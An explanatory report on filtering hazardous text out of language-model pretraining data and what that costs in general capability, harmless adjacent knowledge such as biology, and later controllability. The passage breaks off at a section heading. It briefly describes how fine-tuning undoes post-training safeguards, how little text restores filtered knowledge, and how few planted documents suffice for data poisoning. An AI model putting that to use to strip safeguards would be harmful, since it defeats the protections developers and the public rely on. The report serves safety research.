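# What filtering language model pretraining data costs in capability, harmless knowledge and later control

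## What is pretraining data filtering, and what can it cost?

Pretraining data filtering means removing text from the data a language model is first trained on when a rule or classifier flags the text's content. Developers use it to keep a model from learning certain things in the first place, such as abusive language, sexual content, personal data and knowledge relevant to weapons. The removed text usually teaches other things too, so a filtered model may be less capable than its developer intended, or harder to control later.

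A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. Nobody can check that much text by hand. Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers draw from, holds around 250 billion pages (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). Post-training later adjusts the model's behaviour, for example through supervised fine-tuning on example answers or refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

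Safeguards added in post-training leave the knowledge they target inside the model, and further training can bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them.

Some developers now combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data before pretraining, followed by a separate round of safety training. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. Public evidence about the drawbacks of filtering therefore comes mostly from controlled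 experiments on models far smaller than the strongest ones in use.

### How a filter decides what to remove

Albalak and colleagues break every data selection method into two parts, a function that scores each piece of text and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision. In filtering, the decision is whether to keep or remove the text. The two common kinds of filter are keyword blocklists, which score a text by counting forbidden terms, and trained classifiers, small language models that estimate from the whole passage how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject.

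O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist and then a classifier to keep biothreat-related knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They built the blocklist of 6,178 entries by having a larger language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. Because the list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics", a match alone is weak evidence that a document contains biothreat-related knowledge, so a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could review the rest.

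The classifier gives each document a probability, and the researchers choose the threshold above which a document is removed. In the final phase of pretraining, which used a richer mix of scientific and instructional text, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier with a very cautious threshold of 0.0105 reduced that to 5.0%, and a threshold of 0.5 reduced it to 2.0%. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of the target text that the filter removes, but usually lowers precision, the share of the removed text that belonged to the target.

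A developer also has to choose the unit of removal. Document-level filtering drops the whole document when the filter flags it. Token-level filtering acts on the flagged words alone. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two versions of the latter:

- With loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the text as context, but the model receives no training signal for predicting them.
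- With removal, a neutral placeholder also replaces the flagged tokens, so that the model never processes them at all.

One filtering classifier's training set includes an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article, whereas a token filter can hide a few words and keep the farming information. Masking the loss on those words keeps the context readable, though the model may still learn something from processing them. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

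### Target, adjacent and general domains

The target domain is the knowledge or behaviour that the filter should keep out. Adjacent domains are harmless subjects that share vocabulary, facts or concepts with the target, and the general domain is everything else. If the target is weapons-relevant virology, college biology is adjacent and history is general. Some knowledge is hard to sort this way because it is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a vaccine developer and an attacker could both use knowledge of how a virus enters a cell.

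The labels are relative, so a subject can be the target in one experiment and adjacent in another. Rathi and Radford filter out medicine and treat biology as adjacent. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia with biology as the target and medicine among the adjacent subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the same arrangement as Rathi and Radford.

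| Experiment | Target domain | Adjacent domain | General domain | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biothreat-related biology | High-school and college biology | 53 other exam subjects, including history and law | 6.9 billion |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | Scientific preprints and philosophy papers | 1.8 billion |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Biology | Educational web text that passes the filter | 1.03 billion |
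| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history and society | 254 million |

All four targets are proxies, safer subjects that stand in for the dangerous one. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to the dangerous subject with WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to track weapons-related knowledge. For the other two domains they used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of both scores because these overlap so much with the target that it would be unclear whether a wrong answer was a loss or a success.

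### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Filtering can lower a model's general ability, which is the harm developers check for most readily. Even a paper on viruses can help a model learn grammar, argument and some statistics, so removing enough text like this may make the model worse at subjects unrelated to the topic being filtered.

Filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of subjects close to the filtered one without changing its general ability, and this loss is easy to miss in an average score. Suppose a filter lowers a model's scores in high-school and college biology by ten percentage points each and changes no other score. The unweighted average over the 57 subjects of MMLU falls by about a third of a point, which most readers would take for noise. Filtering can therefore seriously damage the biology knowledge that a student or a nurse would want, even if general performance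 is unharmed.

Filtering may also make a model harder to control later, and tests of knowledge won't detect this. After pretraining, a developer may want to detoxify a model (make it produce fewer insults and slurs) or steer it by shifting its internal activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. Both may be harder if the model has never learned to represent what it should avoid. Rathi and Radford raise this concern about refusals, since a model might need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise a request about it. They cite earlier work in which models that saw more toxic text were easier to align on toxic queries. Measuring this effect requires giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same post-training and comparing how they behave afterwards.

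O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering has a different effect on toxicity, which is largely a tendency to behave in a certain way, than on knowledge of particular facts, such as a laboratory protocol. This is one reason to check whether a result about insults also holds for virology before applying it there.

Filtering itself also takes computation. O'Brien and colleagues put the computation for building and applying their most compute-intensive filter at 0.83% of the training run.

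### Reading loss and accuracy

Most of the experiments report cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. With natural logarithms, one that gave each correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Lower is better, so a filter that works raises the loss on target text and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Small differences are easiest to read as ratios: an increase of 0.1 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 10%.

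Experimenters compute the loss separately on fresh text from each domain, or on the correct answers to test questions. Glarou and Jaggi did both with their largest filtered model, which was trained after the most medical 20% of tokens had been removed from its data. Its loss on general web text was 0.02 lower than an unfiltered model's, a slight improvement. Its loss on the answers to exam questions was higher by 0.03 for general subjects, 0.44 for biology and 1.27 for medicine. A single average would have hidden the harm to biology, which was about a third of the intended harm to medicine.

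Loss can also be expressed as a compute penalty, which makes a difference of a few hundredths in loss easier to weigh against a budget. The experimenter trains unfiltered models of several sizes, plots their loss against the compute each one used, and uses that curve to find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model's loss. If a filtered model trained with 100 units of compute predicts biology only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 80, the filter has in effect wasted 20% of the compute with respect to biology.

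Shilov and colleagues warn that loss may not reflect how a model performs on real tasks, and an average can hide a few very badly predicted tokens among many easy ones. Loss also makes token-level loss masking look better than it is, because masking interferes directly with the loss that the test then measures, so Rathi and Radford added multiple-choice and free-response questions for their largest models.

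Multiple-choice accuracy is a more familiar measure than loss, but it has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is 25% with four options. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 45% corresponds to knowing roughly 27% of the material. If a model already scores 25% without any filter, its accuracy can barely fall however much the filter removes, although its loss can still change. Rathi and Radford had this problem with their smaller models, which were too weak even without filtering for the questions to give any signal.

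A model may be able to score above 25% without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Three language models that received only the answer options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer separately as a continuation of the question, without being given the other options. The most probable answer counts as its choice.

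Even a cleaned test has sampling error. With 868 questions and an accuracy near 35%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two models is weak evidence for or against a loss from filtering.

### What fills the gap

The measured effect of filtering depends on whether the developer replaces the removed text. Suppose a filter flags 20 billion tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. To keep the run at 100 billion tokens, the developer has to add 20 billion tokens of new text or repeat some of the remaining text. The model then trains on 25% more non-target text than it would have without a filter, which alone may improve its general scores. If the developer simply drops the flagged text, the run ends after 80 billion tokens and uses a fifth less compute. General scores may then fall, partly because the model has trained on less text overall.

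Shilov and colleagues used both conventions in one paper. In their filtering runs on children's stories in English and Spanish, they removed the Spanish text that the filter flagged and trained for one pass over the rest. On Wikipedia they kept the number of training steps constant, and the filtered models had a lower final loss on general subjects than the unfiltered model. They attribute this to the extra compute used on text outside biology. Even when they removed only the biology articles, the filtered model's final loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was higher than the unfiltered model's.

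Replacing the filtered text to keep the number of training tokens fixed suits a developer with plenty of spare text and a limited computing budget, as is roughly the case for anyone training on the English-language web. A shorter run without replacement is closer to the situation in a language or specialist field where no replacement text exists. Token-level filtering tends towards the shorter run unless the developer extends training to compensate, because the hidden tokens take up room in the training sequence without contributing any signal.

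What replaces the removed documents also matters. O'Brien and colleagues trained on slightly more than one pass through the filtered data to match the 550 billion tokens used for their unfiltered model. To keep the amount of science similar, they replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had then approved. This probably preserved knowledge of harmless biology, and a developer who used ordinary web pages instead might well measure a larger loss of harmless knowledge from the same filter.

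## Why does removing hazardous text also remove harmless knowledge?

Filters remove some harmless knowledge by mistake, but even a filter that made no mistakes would remove some. A filter can flag harmless documents or drop a long document because of a few hazardous sentences. It can also remove facts that harmless work depends on, and leave the model with less text or less varied text to learn from.

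### False positives

A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes, and a false negative is a target document that it misses. If TP is the number of target documents that the filter removes, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes. Even a low rate can mean poor precision when hazardous text is rare, because a small share of a very large number of harmless documents is still a lot.

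Suppose 5,000 documents in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 are hazardous. A filter with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would remove 4,900 of them, along with 49,750 of the 995,000 harmless documents. Its precision would be 4,900 / 54,650, or about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven removed documents would be harmless.

If the developer had tested the same filter on a balanced set of 5,000 hazardous and 5,000 harmless documents, it would have removed 4,900 and 250 of them, for a precision of 95%. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but hazardous documents make up half of the test set and only 0.5% of the corpus. For a hazardous share π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

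precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A filter's precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a real corpus unless the developer knows roughly how common the target text is in that corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of the documents that their blocklist and classifier together removed from the final phase of pretraining. It includes a news report on oil prices that mentions a new coronavirus variant, and a Wikipedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament that ended early because of the pandemic. The researchers' method for choosing blocklist terms may partly explain these removals. They kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in a set of labelled biology papers were in papers on the target subject. "Coronaviruses" met that standard, but news and sports pages also use such words.

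Some false positives are easy to find because they come from a few large websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web corpus initially filtered with a list of about 4.6 million banned web addresses, most of them pornographic. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list matched 6.04 million. A significant part of these matches came from fewer than 100 wrongly listed sites, including blogging platforms and pop culture news, which the team found by checking every address with more than 4,000 matches by hand. Checking individual sites would help less with passing mentions of a pandemic, which are spread across many unrelated sites.

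### Documents that mix subjects

A document-level filter has to remove the harmless parts of a document along with the hazardous ones. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines an early and severe case, the web corpus C4, whose creators excluded every document containing any word from a blocklist. The list originally served to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it included "sex". A single use of the word was enough to exclude a page about sex education or animal breeding. (Whether such lists also remove more text in minority dialects is a separate question about toxicity filters.)

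Harmless documents are more likely to be removed if they are long. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used counts terms across the whole document, regardless of its length. Their classifier reads long documents in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. If, for illustration, each harmless chunk independently has a 1% chance of scoring too high, a one-chunk web page has a 1% chance of removal and a 30-chunk textbook has a 26% chance. This is unfortunate because textbooks and long reviews are the documents most likely to explain harmless background properly.

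Even documents that a filter is meant to remove contain a good deal of other material. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, scored sentences from the research papers behind the WMDP-Bio test. A sentence scored higher the closer it was to text about manipulating organisms and the further it was from clinical text. With the threshold they chose, 40.5% of the corpus counted as hazardous. That figure depends on the threshold, but a filter that drops these papers whole clearly removes a lot of text that scores as less hazardous. Filtering individual tokens instead is one possible remedy.

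### Facts that serve both kinds of work

Even perfect labels would not solve the problem when hazardous and harmless work use the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist contains "inactivated vaccine" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. Their sample of removed documents includes a summary of research on lung transplant rejection and an encyclopaedia article about combining antibiotics. These documents are much closer to hazardous text than the basketball article, so a better classifier might still misclassify them.

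Lee and colleagues looked for this overlap in the activations of a language model with 14 billion parameters. They recorded the activations just before the model answered questions from WMDP-Bio and from the virology section of MMLU, then reduced each set of 5,120 numbers to the two dimensions along which the questions varied most. The region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions also held 43% of the virology questions. A classifier using all 5,120 numbers might separate the two groups better. Virology is also about the hardest ordinary exam subject to separate from WMDP-Bio, and other subjects probably overlap much less.

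No natural boundary separates hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge, so the developer has to choose one. A wide boundary removes useful medical knowledge, but narrowing it leaves hazardous facts in the data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this choice by using an existing test to define their target, which a developer worried about real weapons knowledge may not be able to do.

Filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of harmless subjects that the filter doesn't target, because knowledge of one subject helps a model learn another. A model can predict an article about a drug more easily if it has trained on text about the cells the drug acts on. This may explain part of the increase in loss on related subjects that Shilov and colleagues measured after removing biology from Wikipedia. However, they gave each article only one category, so some of the increase may come from removing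 medical or chemical content in articles labelled as biology.

### Less text and less varied text

Replacing the removed documents restores the amount of text, but the new documents may not cover the same topics. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the final phase of pretraining were research papers or web pages. The share of scientific writing lost can therefore be much larger than the overall removal rate of 5% or 9%.

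*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) provides some evidence about the value of discarded text. It compared models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl with models trained on versions produced by standard quality filters, one of which kept only 13% of the data. At 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave better results, and the model trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up. Larger models eventually did better on the unfiltered text, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened. At 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss.

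These filters removed text for poor quality, and removed far more than hazard filters usually do, so the result can't be used to predict how much is lost by removing hazardous text. But it suggests that larger models can learn from text that doesn't help small ones. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how much larger models lose from filtering.

### Why developers filter widely anyway

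Models can learn from very little text, which gives developers a strong reason to accept these losses. Rathi and Radford recall an early example from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its training documents were in English, but a few contained short French passages, such as a quoted saying, and researchers could still get some basic French out of the model. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much each token in the training data influenced a model's output and found large differences within single documents, so a short passage may influence a model more than the text around it.

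A model may also work out a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model that was trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and could identify the unnamed city as Paris. Other models trained only on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. These tasks are much simpler than reconstructing a laboratory protocol, but they show that removing every explicit statement of a fact may not prevent a model from learning it.

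A small amount of text can also be enough to restore a lost ability. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their largest filtered model on medical research text, and its loss on such text matched the unfiltered model's after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Concentrated training after pretraining probably teaches a model more than the same number of tokens scattered through a huge corpus. Some of the recovery may also reflect the style of research articles more than their medical content.

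Filters always miss some of the text they are meant to remove. In the children's stories experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that the loss on Spanish fell quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text. They also cite evidence from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the training data. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, a fixed recall becomes less adequate as the corpus grows, because a filter that misses 2% of the hazardous text leaves more of it in a larger corpus. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, though they think much larger models might learn from the few samples the filter misses.

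A developer who wants the model to truly lack the hazardous knowledge therefore lowers the threshold. Suppose that in the invented corpus this raises recall from 98% to 99.5% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. The filter now misses 25 hazardous documents instead of 100, but it removes 149,250 harmless documents instead of 49,750. For each additional hazardous document it catches, it removes more than 1,300 additional harmless ones.

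Researchers deliberately remove some harmless text so that they miss less of the text they are targeting, as O'Brien and colleagues say they did. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter for text about AI systems, built to test whether such text affects how a model behaves. The researchers put recall ahead of precision, and the filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They considered it probably unsuitable for a production model. When Rathi and Radford tried a range of thresholds, the more aggressive ones gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge in sufficiently large models, but they also lowered performance in all areas.

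### How precise was a real filter?

Shilov and colleagues write that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, achieves only 44% precision at 98% recall, and that this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. But the appendix to *Deep Ignorance* reports those figures (44.02% precision and 98.21% recall) for the keyword blocklist, not the classifier. The criticism still partly applies, because both of the main filtered models used only the blocklist for most of pretraining, where it removed 8.42% of documents.

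The 44% also doesn't measure the blocklist's precision on the pretraining corpus, because the test contained a different mix of documents. About 36% of the test documents belonged to the target, far more than in ordinary web text, which raised the measured precision. But the harmless documents were unusually difficult, which lowered it. Many were biology papers, and about 6,600 were web documents that the researchers had collected because the blocklist flagged them, so every one counted as a false positive. Without those web documents, precision was 58%. The published figures imply that the blocklist flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the test, compared with 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus.

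The same appendix allows a more direct estimate. To train their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a larger language model label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. It classed about 8,500 of them as target content, which implies that the blocklist's precision on web text was roughly 11%. If those labels are right and the sample is typical, the blocklist mistakenly removed about 7.5% of all pretraining documents.

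That estimate depends on another model's judgement. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the full corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They acknowledge their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem.

### Harmless facts that survive elsewhere

Removing a document does not necessarily remove the facts in it from the training data, because the web repeats most common facts many times. Rathi and Radford argue that even if a filter removes nearly all of the target text and most of the harmless text, a large enough model can still learn the wanted abilities from the harmless text that remains. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models performed about as well on capability benchmarks when the researchers removed 9.30% of the original data, although they replaced it with other documents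 from the same corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that the filter cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved beneficial capabilities.

Repetition protects some facts from filtering much better than others. If a fact appears in n documents and the filter removes each of them independently with probability q, the chance of losing every copy is qⁿ. If a fact about history appears in three documents, each with a 5% chance of removal, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 8,000. If a fact about how a virus infects cells also appears in three documents, but each has a 60% chance of removal, the chance is 22%. In practice it may be higher, because documents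 about the same fact tend to contain the same flagged words. Broad benchmarks include few questions about facts this specialised, so a model can lose many of them with little change in its score.

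## How much harmless biology was lost when weapons-related text was filtered out?

In August 2025, two groups reported filtering weapons-related text out of pretraining data and testing what else the models had lost. Both found little or no loss of general ability. Neither gives an exact figure for how much harmless biology was lost, and their tests could have missed a moderate loss in school-level biology or a large one in a specialised subject such as virology.

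### The models and their filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in their training data. The main phase of pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text from about 410 million documents. The final phase used another 50 billion tokens, half of them new web text and the rest mostly research papers (23%), instruction data (17%) and Wikipedia (7%). They included more science than the recipe they were following did, because they wanted the unfiltered model to do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio, a test of biothreat-related knowledge.

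They concentrated on two filters:

- The strong filter uses the keyword blocklist alone and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from the final phase.
- The weak filter is identical in the main phase. In the final phase a classifier reviews the documents that the blocklist flags, and only 4.96% are lost. The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had approved.

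The weak filter is therefore weaker only for the last 9% of training. Comparing the two filters mostly shows the effect of removing borderline science at the end of pretraining, when it makes up the largest share of the data.

### Scores with and without filtering

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are the two versions of WMDP-Bio, where a lower score means the filter worked. Guessing would score 25% on both.

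| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without the easily guessed questions | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| PIQA, everyday physical common sense | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
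| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |

On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter halved the model's margin over guessing, from 18.0 points to 9.0. On the other version, which gives a model less help, both filters brought the score close to chance. The weak filter had almost no effect on MMLU, PIQA or HellaSwag. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, which O'Brien and colleagues call a slight regression.

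Some of the loss in the first two rows is a loss of harmless biology, because experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and left the dangerous knowledge itself out. One of its six topics is research on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A sample question asks which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapy researcher would want a model to know.

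### Are the small differences real?

The set contains only one model for each combination of filters, so the researchers have no direct measure of how much two models trained on the same data would differ by chance. Repeating runs would have been expensive, since the computing contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000.

Differences of about two points on MMLU may well be due to chance, judging by other models in the set. The model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model, also lists scores for models that had completed only the main phase of training, which was led by the research organisation EleutherAI. The unfiltered model scored 42.80% on MMLU, a model trained on data filtered with the blocklist alone scored 43.46%, and one trained on data filtered with both the blocklist and the classifier scored 41.04%. Using both removes less text than using the blocklist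 alone, so it is hard to see why it would do more damage.

The same applies to a model trained with a very light filter, which removed 0.94% of documents from the main phase and 2.02% from the final one. It scored 0.8 points lower than the unfiltered model on MMLU, a larger drop than the weak filter caused, even though the weak filter removed far more text.

LAMBADA scores are even less stable. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63.03% to 47.08% during the final phase of training. In a separate check by O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered model scored 51.87% and the weakly filtered one 54.10%, which reduces the weakly filtered model's lead from 7.0 points to 2.2. Averaged over the four general tests, the weakly filtered model is 1.8 points ahead, but nearly all of that comes from LAMBADA, so this average isn't good evidence that filtering improved the model.

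In that separate check, the filtered model went from 1.0 point behind on MMLU to 2.0 points behind after the researchers trained both models further on 98,764 documents of exam questions. The extra training was meant to test whether the filtered model did badly on WMDP-Bio only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the filtered model remained about ten points behind, so unfamiliarity with the format was probably not the reason.

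The evidence for a loss from the strong filter is somewhat stronger. The two models that used only the blocklist in the final phase both scored 43.2% on MMLU, while the three that used the classifier in that phase scored between 43.9% and 44.8%. A real loss of about a point is plausible.

If the 1.7-point loss on MMLU is real, it probably extends beyond biology, perhaps to the medical subjects. Only 720 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions are in high-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics. If every question counts equally, a 25-point fall in all four subjects would lower the total by 1.3 points.

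### What the biology score covers

The central claim in O'Brien and colleagues' abstract is "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". In the results they refer to "non-bio capabilities". They kept the claim and the scores when they published the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The tests broadly support the claim for the weak filter, within chance variation. But the claim doesn't cover harmless biology, which is a related capability.

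The researchers tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They report the results only as bars in a chart, without numbers, next to the scores for other subjects. They describe the effects in that part of the chart as minor.

Together, the two subjects have 454 test questions. For a model that answers about half of them correctly, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models would be about 3.3 points if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because both models answer the same questions. A real loss of three or four points could therefore be mistaken for noise. Such a loss would matter, because a model that scores 50% is only 25 points above guessing.

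The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology, although these are the subjects where a loss is most likely. A lower virology score would be a loss to a medical student revising the subject, even if the researchers intended it. They could have avoided this problem by reporting the two subjects separately, without classing them as either target or harmless.

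A loss of medical knowledge would also be hard to see in the published scores. MMLU has separate tests in anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine and nutrition, but O'Brien and colleagues include them all in a group of 53 subjects they treat as unrelated to biology, and average them with law, history and philosophy. A fall in clinical knowledge alone would barely change that average.

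### Research-level text and college-level questions

The tests are also easier than much of the text that the filters removed. Most of the documents removed from the final phase were research papers, and the researchers found that these were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. Even the weak filter removed:

- a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut
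- a study of small RNA molecules in the blood cells of people with hepatitis B
- an explanation of how to relate protein levels to the progression of prostate cancer
- an answer about modifying the antibiotic amoxicillin so that it works against resistant bacteria.

A model could lose all of this knowledge and still pass a college biology exam, because the questions mostly cover widely repeated facts, which are the most likely to survive filtering.

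Other removals had nothing to do with biology. The researchers thought most of the removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes. One was a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. The filter also removed a set of English-to-French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring, possibly because the classifier's training data was all in English. These errors are little help in estimating how much biology was lost, but they show that a filter with a lower removal rate can still remove harmless text.

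A later experiment provides indirect evidence about the rest. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier considered most likely to be hazardous. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of text from the research papers behind WMDP-Bio raised WMDP-Bio scores noticeably more. This suggests that even the most suspicious removed documents contained a lot of material that contributed little to the knowledge WMDP-Bio tests.

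The format of the tests is another limit. According to EleutherAI, the models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so structured tests suit them best. But a multiple-choice test that shows whether a model recognises an enzyme's function can't show whether the model could explain an unexpected laboratory result or notice a mistake in a treatment plan, which may depend on the same lost background knowledge.

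Measuring how well the filtered models predict new scientific text would partly show how much harmless biology they lost. Glarou and Jaggi, who suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, tested their models on exam questions and also measured how well they predicted abstracts from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post new research. Running the same measurement on the models from O'Brien and colleagues would take little effort, since anyone can download them.

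### Models with little biology to lose

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. The resulting unfiltered model is weak even for its size. In their comparison, it scores 43.2% on the multiple-choice version that leaves out easily guessed questions, while OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented model of similar size, scores 58.3% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6%.

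The model's MMLU score of 44.9% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers, after correcting for guessing. A model like this has probably learned the common facts in a subject but few of the specialised ones. Filtering can't remove specialised knowledge that the model would not have learned, so weak training partly explains a small measured loss.

The results at 6.9 billion parameters don't show whether larger models trained on more text would lose more harmless biology or less. Larger models could lose more because they have more specialised knowledge to lose, or they could lose less because they may be better at learning the same facts from the remaining text. The strongest models in use in 2026 are far more capable than the 6.9-billion-parameter models tested.

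### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, chose a wider target that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also reported more about how the choice of filter affects the result. They compared several ways to score a document:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what to flag
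- a comparison between two models, one of which had trained on harmful text or had examples of it in its prompt, on the principle that a document which this model predicts much better than the other is probably harmful
- a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a list of names associated with weapons, with each document scored by how densely they occur.

The team had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so it had Claude write some. The harmless ones answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, the wider test to which WMDP-Bio belongs. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

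F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model as its main filter and tried two additions, the list of names and a second check by the instructed classifier.

The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the ones Claude wrote for the test. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help either, so the team used only the small model.

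### A third of what?

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models for their main experiment, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. At the threshold they selected, filtering reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a fall of 2.9 percentage points that they report as a 33% reduction.

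The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's margin over guessing was a third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Measuring the loss this way is sensible because a model shouldn't get credit for answers it could have guessed. But the unfiltered model had little of the target knowledge to lose. If each model guessed whenever it hadn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%.

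The percentage is also uncertain because the margin is small. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an error of ±0.4 points but don't explain what kind of error it is. If it is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 22% to 44%.

O'Brien and colleagues removed a larger share of the target knowledge than Anthropic did. On the full WMDP-Bio test, their weak filter reduced the margin over guessing by 42%, from 27.8 points to 16.2, and their strong filter reduced it by 46%. The models and subjects differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, a filter that removes less of the target knowledge should normally do less damage to nearby subjects, so Anthropic's milder reported side effects should be considered together with its smaller benefit.

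### The threshold and harmless science

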